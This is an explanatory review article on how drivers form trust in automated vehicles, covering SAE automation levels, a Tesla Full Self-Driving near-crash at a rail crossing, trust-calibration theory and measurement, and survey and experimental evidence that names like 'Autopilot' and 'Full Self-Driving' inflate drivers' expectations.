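# Calibrated trust in automated vehicles: how users form expectations and how marketing distorts them

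## Automated driving, trust and mental models: the basic ideas

Automated driving systems use sensors and software to do some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. People who use them act on what they believe the car can do, and they may overestimate or underestimate its abilities. Researchers who study how people work with machines call a user's trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Product names, advertising, warnings, safety figures and time behind the wheel all affect that match.

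Craig Doty, an appraiser from Ohio, was driving through fog at about 60 mph on the morning of 8 May 2024. He had switched on Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla option that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A freight train was crossing the road ahead. According to NBC News' *A Tesla owner says his car's ‘self-driving' technology failed*, the car's video shows the boxcars and the flashing red signal at least five seconds before the crash. The car did not slow down. Doty braked hard, steered off the road and hit the crossing arm. "There's no way it doesn't see the train," he remembered thinking. He could see the lights through the fog and assumed that the car could too.

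Doty had reasons for the assumption. He estimated that he had driven 20,000 miles with the feature on, and he found it usually more cautious than he was. The car had failed to slow for another train the previous November, but he blamed the sharp turn just before that crossing. Tesla told buyers on its website that the car would "be able to drive itself almost anywhere with minimal driver intervention". Farther down the same page, it said that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

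The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is now studying how FSD behaves when glare, fog or dust weakens its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, or gave no alert until just before impact. Without an earlier alert, a driver has no good way of knowing whether the cameras still have a clear view of the road.

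### The levels, and the step that matters to the user

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels. The scheme comes from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industries.

| Level | SAE's name | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive, while the system handles either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Watch the road and stay responsible, while the system handles both |
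| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Be ready to take over when the system asks or fails |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, under any conditions |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use at the time, not to the car, so one car can offer several levels on a single trip. The level describes the role that the design gives to the human, whatever the human actually does. Someone who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. The level also doesn't measure safety, since a Level 4 system could in principle drive badly.

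For the user, the big step is from supervised to driverless operation, because it changes who must act when something goes wrong. With partial automation (Level 2), the driver must step in, and must notice the problem unaided if the system does not detect it. A Level 3 system monitors the road itself and prompts the user to take over when necessary; if nobody responds, it may do no more than stop in its lane. A driverless system (Level 4) must bring the car to a safe state without help. A Level 2 driver therefore needs a fairly accurate picture of the system's weaknesses on every trip, while a passenger in a driverless car needs one mainly when deciding whether to get in.

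*Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) cites a 2018 survey in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had trouble with the levels of automation in between.

Super Cruise, from General Motors, is a typical Level 2 system of late 2026. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on approved roads but must keep their eyes on the road. GM plans to release a version in 2028 that lets them look away. *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026) quotes the market analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who says consumers become more willing to pay once driving is eyes-off, because it gives them time back. This matters when reading advertisements for supervised systems, because a Level 2 car cannot give buyers the benefit they most want.

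Mercedes-Benz sells a more ambitious supervised system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, which handles point-to-point trips. King (2026) reviewed it as a "Level 2++" system in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*. SAE has no such level. The plus signs are used to advertise a wider range of abilities, but the driver has the same duty to supervise as at Level 2.

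Some carmakers are pulling back from Level 3. Padeanu (2026) reported in November, in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, that BMW has dropped its Personal Pilot L3 system from the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand. In August, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) that Mercedes is putting more weight on supervised systems and that Stellantis has shelved a Level 3 project that never reached customers. Analysts quoted there blame high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use. Because the car takes on part of the responsibility at Level 3, its maker also faces heavier testing and more legal risk.

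Driverless service has become ordinary in some American cities. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that it operated in 14 cities in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state data showing about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California that month. Supervised and driverless cars therefore share the same streets, and people commonly call both "self-driving", a term SAE advises against.

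### Operating conditions, mental models, trust and reliance

Makers design every system below Level 5 for particular roads, weather, speeds and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the system's "operational design domain". The explainer *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A system can be excellent inside its conditions and useless outside them, so there is no single answer to how good it is.

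A mental model is the user's understanding, not necessarily technical, of what a system does, when it fails and what it needs from the user. Doty seems to have believed that the car drove more carefully than he did and that anything he could see was also visible to its cameras. The first belief fitted most of his 20,000 miles, but the second was wrong at the crossing. Ordinary driving would not have shown him that error.

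Trust is the attitude that a system will do what the user needs in a situation that carries risk. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do the task. The two usually occur together, but not always. A tired driver may rely on a system without much trusting it, and a driver who trusts the system completely may leave it off for a short trip. Overtrust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and undertrust is less. The same driver can do both in one afternoon, by overestimating the car in fog and underestimating it on a dry motorway.

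### Where the ideas come from

The terms "trust" and "mental model" were applied to machines before automated cars. Bonnie Muir argued in 1987 that people's trust in machines could be studied much as psychologists study trust between people, and later authors credit that work with the idea that trust should be calibrated to a machine's abilities. In this account, as Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise it, understanding comes before trust, and the operator needs an accurate mental model to understand and predict what the system will do.

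Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley shifted the focus from trust as an attitude to how people use automation. They defined misuse as relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and they attributed much of it to false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the person left in charge. Abuse matters for cars because a driver's misuse or disuse may begin with a designer's or manager's decision.

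Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, joined the two lines of work. In their model, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all disrupt this process, so trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. Overtrust leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call "distrust", leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. They also separated three kinds of information on which trust can rest: how well the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. A driver mostly has information about performance, and only from one car.

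The three works concern operators in general, including many with training, such as pilots, ships' officers and plant staff. A car buyer may have no training at all. The theory applies reasonably well to car buyers, but it doesn't explain how an ordinary customer is supposed to acquire the accurate mental model it requires.

### Where a user's mental model comes from

In practice the customer pieces it together. The sources below follow roughly the order in which a buyer meets them.

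1. The product name. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from an American institute that insurers fund, counts it among the first things a driver learns about a feature.
2. Advertising, in the wide sense that takes in the maker's website, staged demonstrations and the chief executive's remarks.
3. News, social media and other people. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. Millions of people have watched the video of Doty's crash, and for some of them it may be most of what they know about FSD.
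4. The seller, who can demonstrate the system and explain its limits, or can hand over the keys.
5. The owner's manual. It usually holds the fullest account, but Novakazi notes that drivers find manuals too technical and abstract and make little use of them.
6. Warnings, such as a notice on a web page or a message on the screen, that the system may fail or that the driver must stay attentive.
7. Safety figures: crash rates that makers publish, and ratings from independent testers.
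8. Use. Each drive either confirms the picture or corrects it.
9. The car's own displays and alerts, which are the only source that can describe the situation at this moment. A vehicle ahead may vanish from the screen when it goes over the crest of a hill, for example, because the radar has lost it.

The order matters because early sources influence how drivers interpret later ones. In the framework of the review *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), personality, media and acquaintances give a new driver an initial mental model, which sets expectations before the first trip. Using the vehicle then adjusts the model. The review also argues that miles are a poor measure of experience and that the variety of situations matters more. Doty's case fits this argument, since he had driven many miles but very few of them can have involved trains in fog.

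A passenger in a driverless taxi has fewer sources of information than a car buyer, with no seller to ask and no manual to study. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) tells residents of San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa simply that anyone can download the app and hail a ride. Passengers have to form their expectations mostly from reputation, published safety figures and their first few trips.

### What makers know, and what each error costs

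Manufacturers know much more about their systems than their customers do. They chose the sensors, ran the tests and can collect data from a whole fleet, so a failure too rare for a single driver to encounter may appear many times in their records. The NHTSA file illustrates this gap. Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 the regulator still did not know which cars had received the update, and owners were unlikely to know more.

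Outsiders often cannot look up the information they lack. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged; Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, again encountered redacted federal records in November. NHTSA has demanded material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" because it may show what the company knew about the weaknesses of relying on cameras alone, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

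A carmaker can know far more about its product than its customers do and still have an incomplete picture of it. Tesla told the regulator, NHTSA, that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Drivers who trust a system too much can miss hazards. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's more basic assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing its driver. The system neither warned nor braked, and the driver did not react. Federal investigators, quoted by Novakazi, wrote of "inattention due to overreliance". She adds that investigators who find human error should go on to examine what the driver believed.

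Undertrust is harder to see, because crash reports don't show whether a system the driver chose not to use would have prevented the crash. The loss also depends on how much safety the system adds, which is uncertain for partial automation. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said only that current automation "could potentially improve safety", and warned that poor understanding could create new risks. A driver who distrusts a Level 2 system and steers by hand may lose little besides comfort. But if a driverless taxi is safer than the person who would otherwise have driven, someone who refuses to ride in it loses all of that benefit on every trip.

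## What it means for trust to match performance

Saying that a driver trusts a car too much means comparing the driver's trust with the car's performance. Lee and See named calibration, resolution and specificity as three properties of a good match between trust and performance. A driver's trust can have one of these properties without the others.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, in its narrow sense, concerns only the level of trust. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below it.

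Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a driver rates their trust in a car at 6 out of 7 on a dry motorway and 5.8 in heavy snow that has covered half its sensors. The driver's trust has poor resolution because it barely dropped when the car became far less capable. Trust with good resolution can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it rises and falls with every change in the car's ability but is always two points too high.

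Specificity is how well a driver's trust distinguishes between a car's functions and between situations. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust a car to keep its lane but doubt that it will notice a stationary lorry. With high temporal specificity, trust changes with the car's ability as the weather or the road changes. Craig Doty's trust in his Tesla lacked temporal specificity, since it did not drop when he drove into fog.

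Researchers now often call all of this "calibrated trust". *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on lay people's reactions to an AI model's stated limits, argues that useful interventions help people recognise when reliability is high or low and adapt accordingly, which raising or lowering their average trust does not do.

Functional specificity raises a newer problem in cars that also talk to the driver, because experience with one ability might mislead people about another. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats this as an open question. For example, a good conversation after a botched manoeuvre might restore a driver's acceptance before the car's driving has improved. The paper proposes varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately, then observing what people delegate.

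### Measuring trust and measuring performance

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people report and do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust. At least sixteen used the Trust in Automation Scale, a questionnaire, and many combined a questionnaire with a measure of behaviour. In driving studies, researchers usually record where people look, how fast they take over control, or how much of the driving they leave to the car. A few researchers have also measured skin conductance and brain activity.

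These measures sometimes agree. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites work by Hergeth and colleagues, who found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they looked up to monitor the system. But Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may also rely on automation simply to save effort. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers define calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different things but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions.

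Questionnaires about a person's general outlook are also a poor guide. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant, and people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can and can't do, an explanation Lee and See thought worth investigating.

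A single questionnaire at the end of a drive cannot capture temporal specificity, which is how closely trust follows changes in the automation's capability over time. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) instead collected a trust rating at every intersection. Participants started from such different levels of trust that, according to the paper, one general model may not describe them all.

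Laboratory researchers can easily establish a system's performance because they decide how often it fails. One experiment in the survey used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. For a real car, researchers need failure rates from the road or expert ratings. Wischnewski and colleagues' survey found no field studies among the 96 studies it covered.

Even with good data on both, trust and performance are measured on scales with no common unit. A trust score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any number of failures per million miles. Trust scores rank people, but a 6 does not mean twice as much trust as a 3. The scales also cover different ranges. A system that fails once in 50,000 trips succeeds 99.998% of the time, and one that fails once in 5,000,000 trips succeeds 99.99998% of the time. An honest user would rate both 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, although the first fails a hundred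 times as often.

A single failure rate also combines errors that people react to differently. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, 2025) found that users trusted an automated system more when its errors were false alarms than when they were missed events, even though they did better at the task when the errors were misses.

Trust and performance have no common unit, so researchers have mostly made relative comparisons. They give one group a reliable system and another a poor one, and treat trust as calibrated if the first group reports more of it. Wischnewski and colleagues object that both groups might still overtrust their systems. Correlations have a similar weakness, because trust can rise and fall with reliability but still change too much or too little.

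Eighteen of the 96 papers took a more direct approach and compared behaviour with an ideal. In one of these experiments, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images a sensible person would delegate. Delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This method works well when the experimenter sets the payoffs, but nobody sets them on a public road.

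### Engineers' ratings against users' trust

*Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?* (Walker, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) uses a five-point scale for both user trust and engineers' estimates of a car's reliability. The car was a modified Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was developing as a Level 4 vehicle for a university campus, and it had no road record yet. Three engineers who had worked on its control and path-planning software imagined the finished car in nine urban scenes, drawn from above, and rated how reliably it would behave, from 1 (could not handle the scene safely) to 5 (would handle it perfectly).

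Sixty-two students and university staff, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before, then experienced the same scenes in a driving simulator. The simulation paused just before the difficult moment, and participants rated how sure they were that the vehicle could handle it, without ever seeing what it did next.

| Scene | Users' median trust | Engineers' median rating | Users compared with engineers |
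|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary bus | 3 | 4 | Undertrust |
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 | 4 | Undertrust |
| Roadblock | 3 | 4 | Undertrust |
| Junction with a crossing lorry | 4 | 3 | Overtrust |
| Uphill road | 5 | 4 | Overtrust |
| Obstacle, curve, car, roundabout (each) | 4 | 4 | No significant difference |

At the junction, most users believed the car would get across safely, while the engineers worried about whether it would detect the lorry. At the roadblock, users hesitated because they couldn't tell what the car would do after it detected the barrier.

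The nine medians average 3.8 for the users and 3.9 for the engineers. Averaging medians is crude, but it suggests that these users would have seemed almost perfectly calibrated if asked a single question about the car as a whole. Their trust lacked specificity, but their errors went in both directions and cancelled out in the average.

The comparison is weaker than the matching scales suggest. The engineers rated how reliable the car would be, while the users rated how sure they were, so a user who answered 3 may have had no idea how the car would perform rather than expecting it to fail fairly often. There were also only three engineers, and they disagreed widely about the roundabout. They saw the whole scene from above, whereas users saw it from the driver's seat. Walker and colleagues defend the overhead view as a way to get a detached judgment from the experts, and they accept that nobody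 yet knew the car's true reliability. They showed that users and engineers disagreed, but road tests would still have to establish which group was right.

The users' general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale over the session, which is a little worrying because they had not watched the car complete any of the nine scenes.

### Trust and behaviour in 26 drivers

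*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) reports a South Korean simulator experiment that looked for signs of trust in drivers' behavior. After five minutes of practice with a Level 3 system, 26 students went through four takeover requests in a fixed order: a disabled vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian crossing illegally. While the car drove itself, they tapped targets on a tablet. They filled in a nine-item trust questionnaire after the practice and again after each takeover.

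Drivers who began with low trust gained 1.37 points on a seven-point scale by the third takeover, and those who began with high trust gained 0.69. Trust then levelled off in both groups. People who reported more trust also tapped more targets, with a correlation of 0.43. Reaction times at takeover did not change significantly over the four requests and did not differ between the groups. The authors cautiously conclude that calibrated trust can go together with timely takeovers.

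Calling this trust "calibrated" goes beyond the data, because the experiment did not measure the system's capability separately and so cannot show how much trust was warranted. Trust that rose and then settled may have settled at the right level or well above it. Participants were also told to do as well as they could on the tablet and to take over as quickly as possible, which left less room for trust to affect either.

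The study found no statistically significant delay, but there may still have been one. The 90% confidence interval for the change between the first and fourth takeovers ran from 0.21 seconds faster to 0.47 seconds slower. At 120 km/h, a car covers more than 15 metres in 0.47 seconds. The researchers think this would matter little when the driver has several seconds' warning, but could matter in a sudden emergency.

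Trust is hard to infer from behaviour. In an older experiment by Helldin and colleagues, described by Walker and colleagues, some drivers had a display showing how well the car was performing. They trusted the system less than drivers without the display, yet they spent less time looking at the road and took over faster when they had to. A researcher with only the gaze data might have concluded that they trusted it more.

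### What the mathematical models add

A mathematical model can at least put trust and reliability on one scale. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes after every success or failure. The model keeps two running totals. A success adds a weight s to one total, and a failure adds a weight f to the other. Predicted trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. If the system succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

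r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

In Guo and Yang's model, trust stabilizes with experience, but it matches the system's reliability only when successes and failures have equal weight. They found that failures weighed more than successes for most people. With the weights in one of their illustrations, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, predicted trust in a system that works 90% of the time settles at about 0.78. A person with these weights would continue to undertrust the system however long they used it.

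Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had rated their trust in simulated surveillance drones after each trial. Its predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some participants updated their trust much as the theory predicts, while others swung between high and low trust or hardly trusted the drones at all.

Wen and Mounir (2025) apply the same mathematical core to driving in *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety*, an SAE technical paper. They add terms that let trust fade or drift over time, and inputs for context and signals from the car. They also look for thresholds at which the car should give an alert or an explanation. In simulated driving scenarios, the model reproduced growing overtrust after a run of good outcomes and falling trust after failures or warnings.

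The thresholds are the useful addition because they turn a description of trust into something an engineer could build. But simulated scenarios can show only that the equations produce familiar patterns, not that real drivers cross the thresholds when the model predicts they will. Drivers as varied as Guo and Yang's participants would probably need different thresholds. The model also needs an independent measure of what the car can do in the current conditions. Without it, an engineer could predict a driver's trust accurately and still not know whether it was too high.

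### The argument that trust should follow performance

Kraus (2019) states in *The more you know* that a user's trust should ideally correspond exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

1. Handing a task to the car brings a benefit, and exposes the user to a loss if the car fails.
2. Handing over pays only when the chance of failure multiplied by the loss is smaller than the benefit.
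3. The chance of failure depends on the system and on the conditions at the time.
4. Trust influences whether people hand over.

Therefore trust should be high where the chance of failure is low enough for handing over to pay, and low where it is not.

A hypothetical system may drive unsupervised in any weather. Each trip the user hands over is worth 1 unit in time and comfort, and a failure does 1,000,000 units of harm.

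| Conditions | Chance of failure per trip | Expected loss | Net result of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear motorway | 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.2 | Gain of 0.8 |
| Fog | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Loss of 19 |

A user who trusts the system equally in both conditions and always hands it control makes a mistake only in fog, while one who always refuses does so only on the clear motorway. The second mistake is much less serious, with a loss of 0.8 units a trip, but most drivers would have far more chances to make it.

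If one trip in 50 is foggy, the expected loss averages about 0.6 per trip. That is below the benefit of 1, so a user who relied on the average alone would use the system on every trip. Over 50 trips, that user would gain about 20 units, while one who took the wheel in fog would gain about 39. Published crash rates that combine different roads and weather can hide the same kind of difference between conditions.

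*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of such losses. Reliance loss comes from using an AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI does better from cases where the human does. In the example, the ideal user hands over 49 trips out of 50. A user who also hands over 49, but drives on a clear day and lets the car drive in the fog, has the right rate of use, so a researcher who recorded only how often people used the system would miss the mistake. This user gains about 19 units, slightly less than one who always hands over.

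The example leaves out the risk of driving by hand. If the user's own chance of crashing in that fog were 1 in 40,000, with an expected loss of 25, the system would be the better driver after all, though staying at home might be better still. The right choice depends on how the system performs compared with the alternatives, so a driver who misjudges their own skill can choose wrongly even if they know exactly how well the car performs.

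### How well the argument survives objections

One objection is that users can't match their trust to performance that nobody knows. Failure rates are uncertain, and a software update can change them overnight. Personal experience doesn't help much with rare failures either. If a system fails on 1 in 50,000 foggy trips, a user has a 98% chance of completing a thousand such trips without a failure.

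The user can still do this calculation when uncertain about the system's performance. Suppose the user of the invented system fears that a faulty update has made it as bad on the clear motorway as it used to be in fog. Handing over is still the better choice if the chance of this is below about 4%. Above that, the user should drive until better evidence arrives. This is a reason for caution after a major update, even one that the maker describes as an improvement. But users would need to know that the update had happened and roughly what it might have changed, which is a heavy burden.

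*Trust in automated vehicles* accepts that calibration is, in theory, an objective measurement of the balance between trust and capability. It argues that in practice researchers assess calibration by judgment, and learn more that way about how and why people use automation. For example, it counts a driver who gets ready because a takeover request seems imminent as well calibrated, and a person who distrusts a car that drives safely and legally as badly calibrated, without needing a trust score or a failure rate for either. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed way of deciding where one "situation" ends and another begins, which makes it hard to match trust to performance situation by situation.

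This objection applies only if trust must match performance exactly, and the argument doesn't require that. To choose correctly between handing over control and driving, the user only needs to know whether the risk is above or below the acceptable threshold. In the invented example, that threshold is a failure chance of 1 in 1,000,000, so a user who thinks the fog risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 50,000 still correctly decides to drive. Judgment can't fully replace performance data, though, because someone has to know that the car drives safely before calling a person's distrust mistaken.

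Partial automation (Level 2), which the driver must supervise, requires a larger change to the argument because the relevant performance is that of driver and car together. A crash normally requires the system to make a mistake and the driver to miss it. In another invented example, a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 trips and an attentive driver misses one error in 1,000, which gives one crash in 1,000,000 trips. The maker then improves the software, and the system errs once in 10,000 trips. The driver notices the improvement, starts reading messages and now misses one error in 10. The result is one crash in 100,000 trips, ten times the earlier rate.

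The driver in this case was right that the car had improved and raised their trust accordingly, but was wrong to supervise it less. In Premise 2, the chance of failure is a fact that the user only has to estimate, but under supervision the chance of a crash depends partly on how trust affects the user's attention. The choice is also different, because the driver is deciding how closely to watch, and not watching is unsafe. *Trust in automated vehicles* makes the related proposal that calibration should include drivers' belief in their ability to regain control and recover from the system's errors. Drivers can overestimate that ability as easily as they can overestimate the car.

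Finally, trust can match performance by luck. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes a stricter standard from automation research, under which trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Wischnewski and colleagues give reputation and a human-like appearance as examples of what can raise trust without making a system more reliable. A buyer who trusts a car because of its name may turn out to be right. But the name stays the same in fog or after a bad update, so it gives the buyer no reason to trust the car less when it performs worse.

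## How product names and advertising shape expectations

*Designing for calibrated trust* (Valentine, Smit and Kim, 2021) reports that research on trust in automated cars has concentrated on the displays inside them. The study drew on interviews with 16 experts on automated vehicles and related fields, and focused on the period before first use, when a maker has to explain what the system is for, where its limits are and what the user remains responsible for. Poor communication within the company can undermine that explanation. One expert complained that data scientists can't explain their work to colleagues from other fields, and a marketing department that doesn't understand a system's limits will struggle to describe them.

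### How promotion changes belief

People interpret a new product name using words they already know. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) quotes Christopher Hart, a board member of the federal agency that investigated the 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida. Hart feared that drivers would conclude from the word "autopilot" that they "need not pay any attention to the driving task". Pilots know that an aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, but many car buyers may not.

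"Self-driving" has a more definite meaning. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that the term correctly refers only to a system whose user does not need to pay attention. When Tesla began letting customers test Full Self-Driving in October 2020, the software could park, stay in a lane, cruise on highways and stop at red lights, according to Fortune (2020). Customers who took the name in its accepted sense would have wrongly believed that they did not need to pay attention.

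Pictures in advertising can contradict a car's manual, which few drivers read. Tesla's manual calls Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", so a photograph of a driver with both hands in their lap would show a use that the manual rules out. The researcher McGehee, quoted in the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench, objects to campaigns that present driver assistance as "self-driving" or "driverless", because viewers could draw dangerous conclusions.

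A chief executive's remarks could plausibly outweigh small print too, because they reach the public as news and come from someone who ought to know the product. The experiments and surveys below did not test this. Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026) complains of "constant false promises by the company's CEO", but that is an opinion and doesn't measure how drivers interpreted the promises.

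Promises about future software cause a different confusion. When a company sells a feature today for what it will do after updates, buyers have to separate what it does now from what is promised, although both carry the same name. Many people seem to confuse the two. In *What Does It Mean?*, Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) surveyed 2,186 people for the UK Department for Transport in March 2025. They asked whether a car that drives itself for part of a journey without anyone paying attention was already on sale in Britain. About half either wrongly thought so or didn't know, and those who thought so mostly named Tesla. These people were more likely to misjudge how much attention Full Self-Driving needs (58% were wrong, against 43% of those who knew that no such car was on sale). The survey can't show where they got the idea, which could have come from the name, the news or the company's forecasts.

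### What people infer from a name alone

The best-known evidence on names comes from a telephone survey that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran in 2018. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the results from a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers. The survey covered five Level 2 systems then on sale: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Interviewers gave each driver two of the names at random, without the carmakers' brands or any description, and asked which activities would be safe while the system was on. About 800 people judged each name.

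In a survey about five names for driver assistance systems, 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot. The figure was 33% or lower for the other names. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports 33% for ProPilot Assist and 21% for Traffic Jam Assist. With Autopilot on, 34% thought it safe to talk on a mobile phone, 16% to send texts, 8% to watch a film and 6% to nap, while 3% thought napping was safe with the other systems. Autopilot had the highest figure for every activity, and the other four names differed less from one another.

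Random assignment makes it unlikely that the Autopilot group contained more reckless people by chance. But Autopilot had been in the news for years by 2018, so the 48% reflects what people had already heard about the product as well as the name itself.

A modest name can also cause undertrust by leaving people unaware of something the car does well. In the survey, "safe" was a reasonable answer for Super Cruise, which is a hands-free system, but at least two-thirds of people did not give it.

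In the British survey, which is newer, Moss and colleagues asked all respondents how much attention the driver needs to pay when each of five features is on. All five are supervised systems, so the correct answer is full attention.

| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention (correct) | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
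| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Far more people were wrong about Full Self-Driving (44%) than about Ford's BlueCruise (26%). But even fewer people were right about BlueCruise than about Full Self-Driving, so its lower error rate doesn't make it the clearer name. People who don't understand "BlueCruise" mostly know that they don't, while many who hear "Full Self-Driving" think they understand it. Being unsure is probably safer, since it gives a driver a reason to find out what the system can do.

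Promotion can't have caused all of the wrong answers. When Moss and colleagues described an ordinary motorway drive with cruise control, which only holds a set speed, 27% of respondents still underestimated the attention needed. Some people misjudge any feature that takes over part of the driving, whatever its maker calls it.

### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness tested whether a belief that comes from a name survives proper instructions and a real drive, which a survey can't show. They did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that American motoring clubs support. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington who had never used a Level 2 system and had them all drive the same car, a Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its badges covered. Half learned that the system was called "DriveAssist" and half that it was called "AutonoDrive".

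The materials differed in emphasis as well as name. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do and how much work it saved. In each group, 15 people read a glossy booklet, 15 watched a video and 15 rode along while a researcher demonstrated the feature. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put her hands behind her head and smiled, and later unscrewed a water bottle with both hands and drank from it.

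Everyone then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a quiet motorway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and filled in a second one. Some of the questions were about whether the system would act to avoid a collision if the driver did nothing. The table shows, for each of six of the eight situations, the share of participants who thought it probably or definitely would.

| Situation | DriveAssist, before drive | AutonoDrive, before drive | DriveAssist, after drive | AutonoDrive, after drive |
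|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alongside moves into your lane | 4% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Slower vehicle cuts in, leaving a small gap | 40% | 67% | 71% | 82% |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 64% | 84% | 80% | 96% |
| Slower motorcycle ahead | 53% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Stopped traffic ahead | 67% | 91% | 76% | 98% |
| Road worker standing in your lane | 16% | 27% | 20% | 29% |

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident on all eight collision questions. It was also significantly more confident on seven of 18 questions about whether the system could handle the speed and steering, for instance on a steep hill or in a long tunnel. Singer and Jenness ran many one-tailed tests, which make a difference in the expected direction easier to find. Even so, chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 18.

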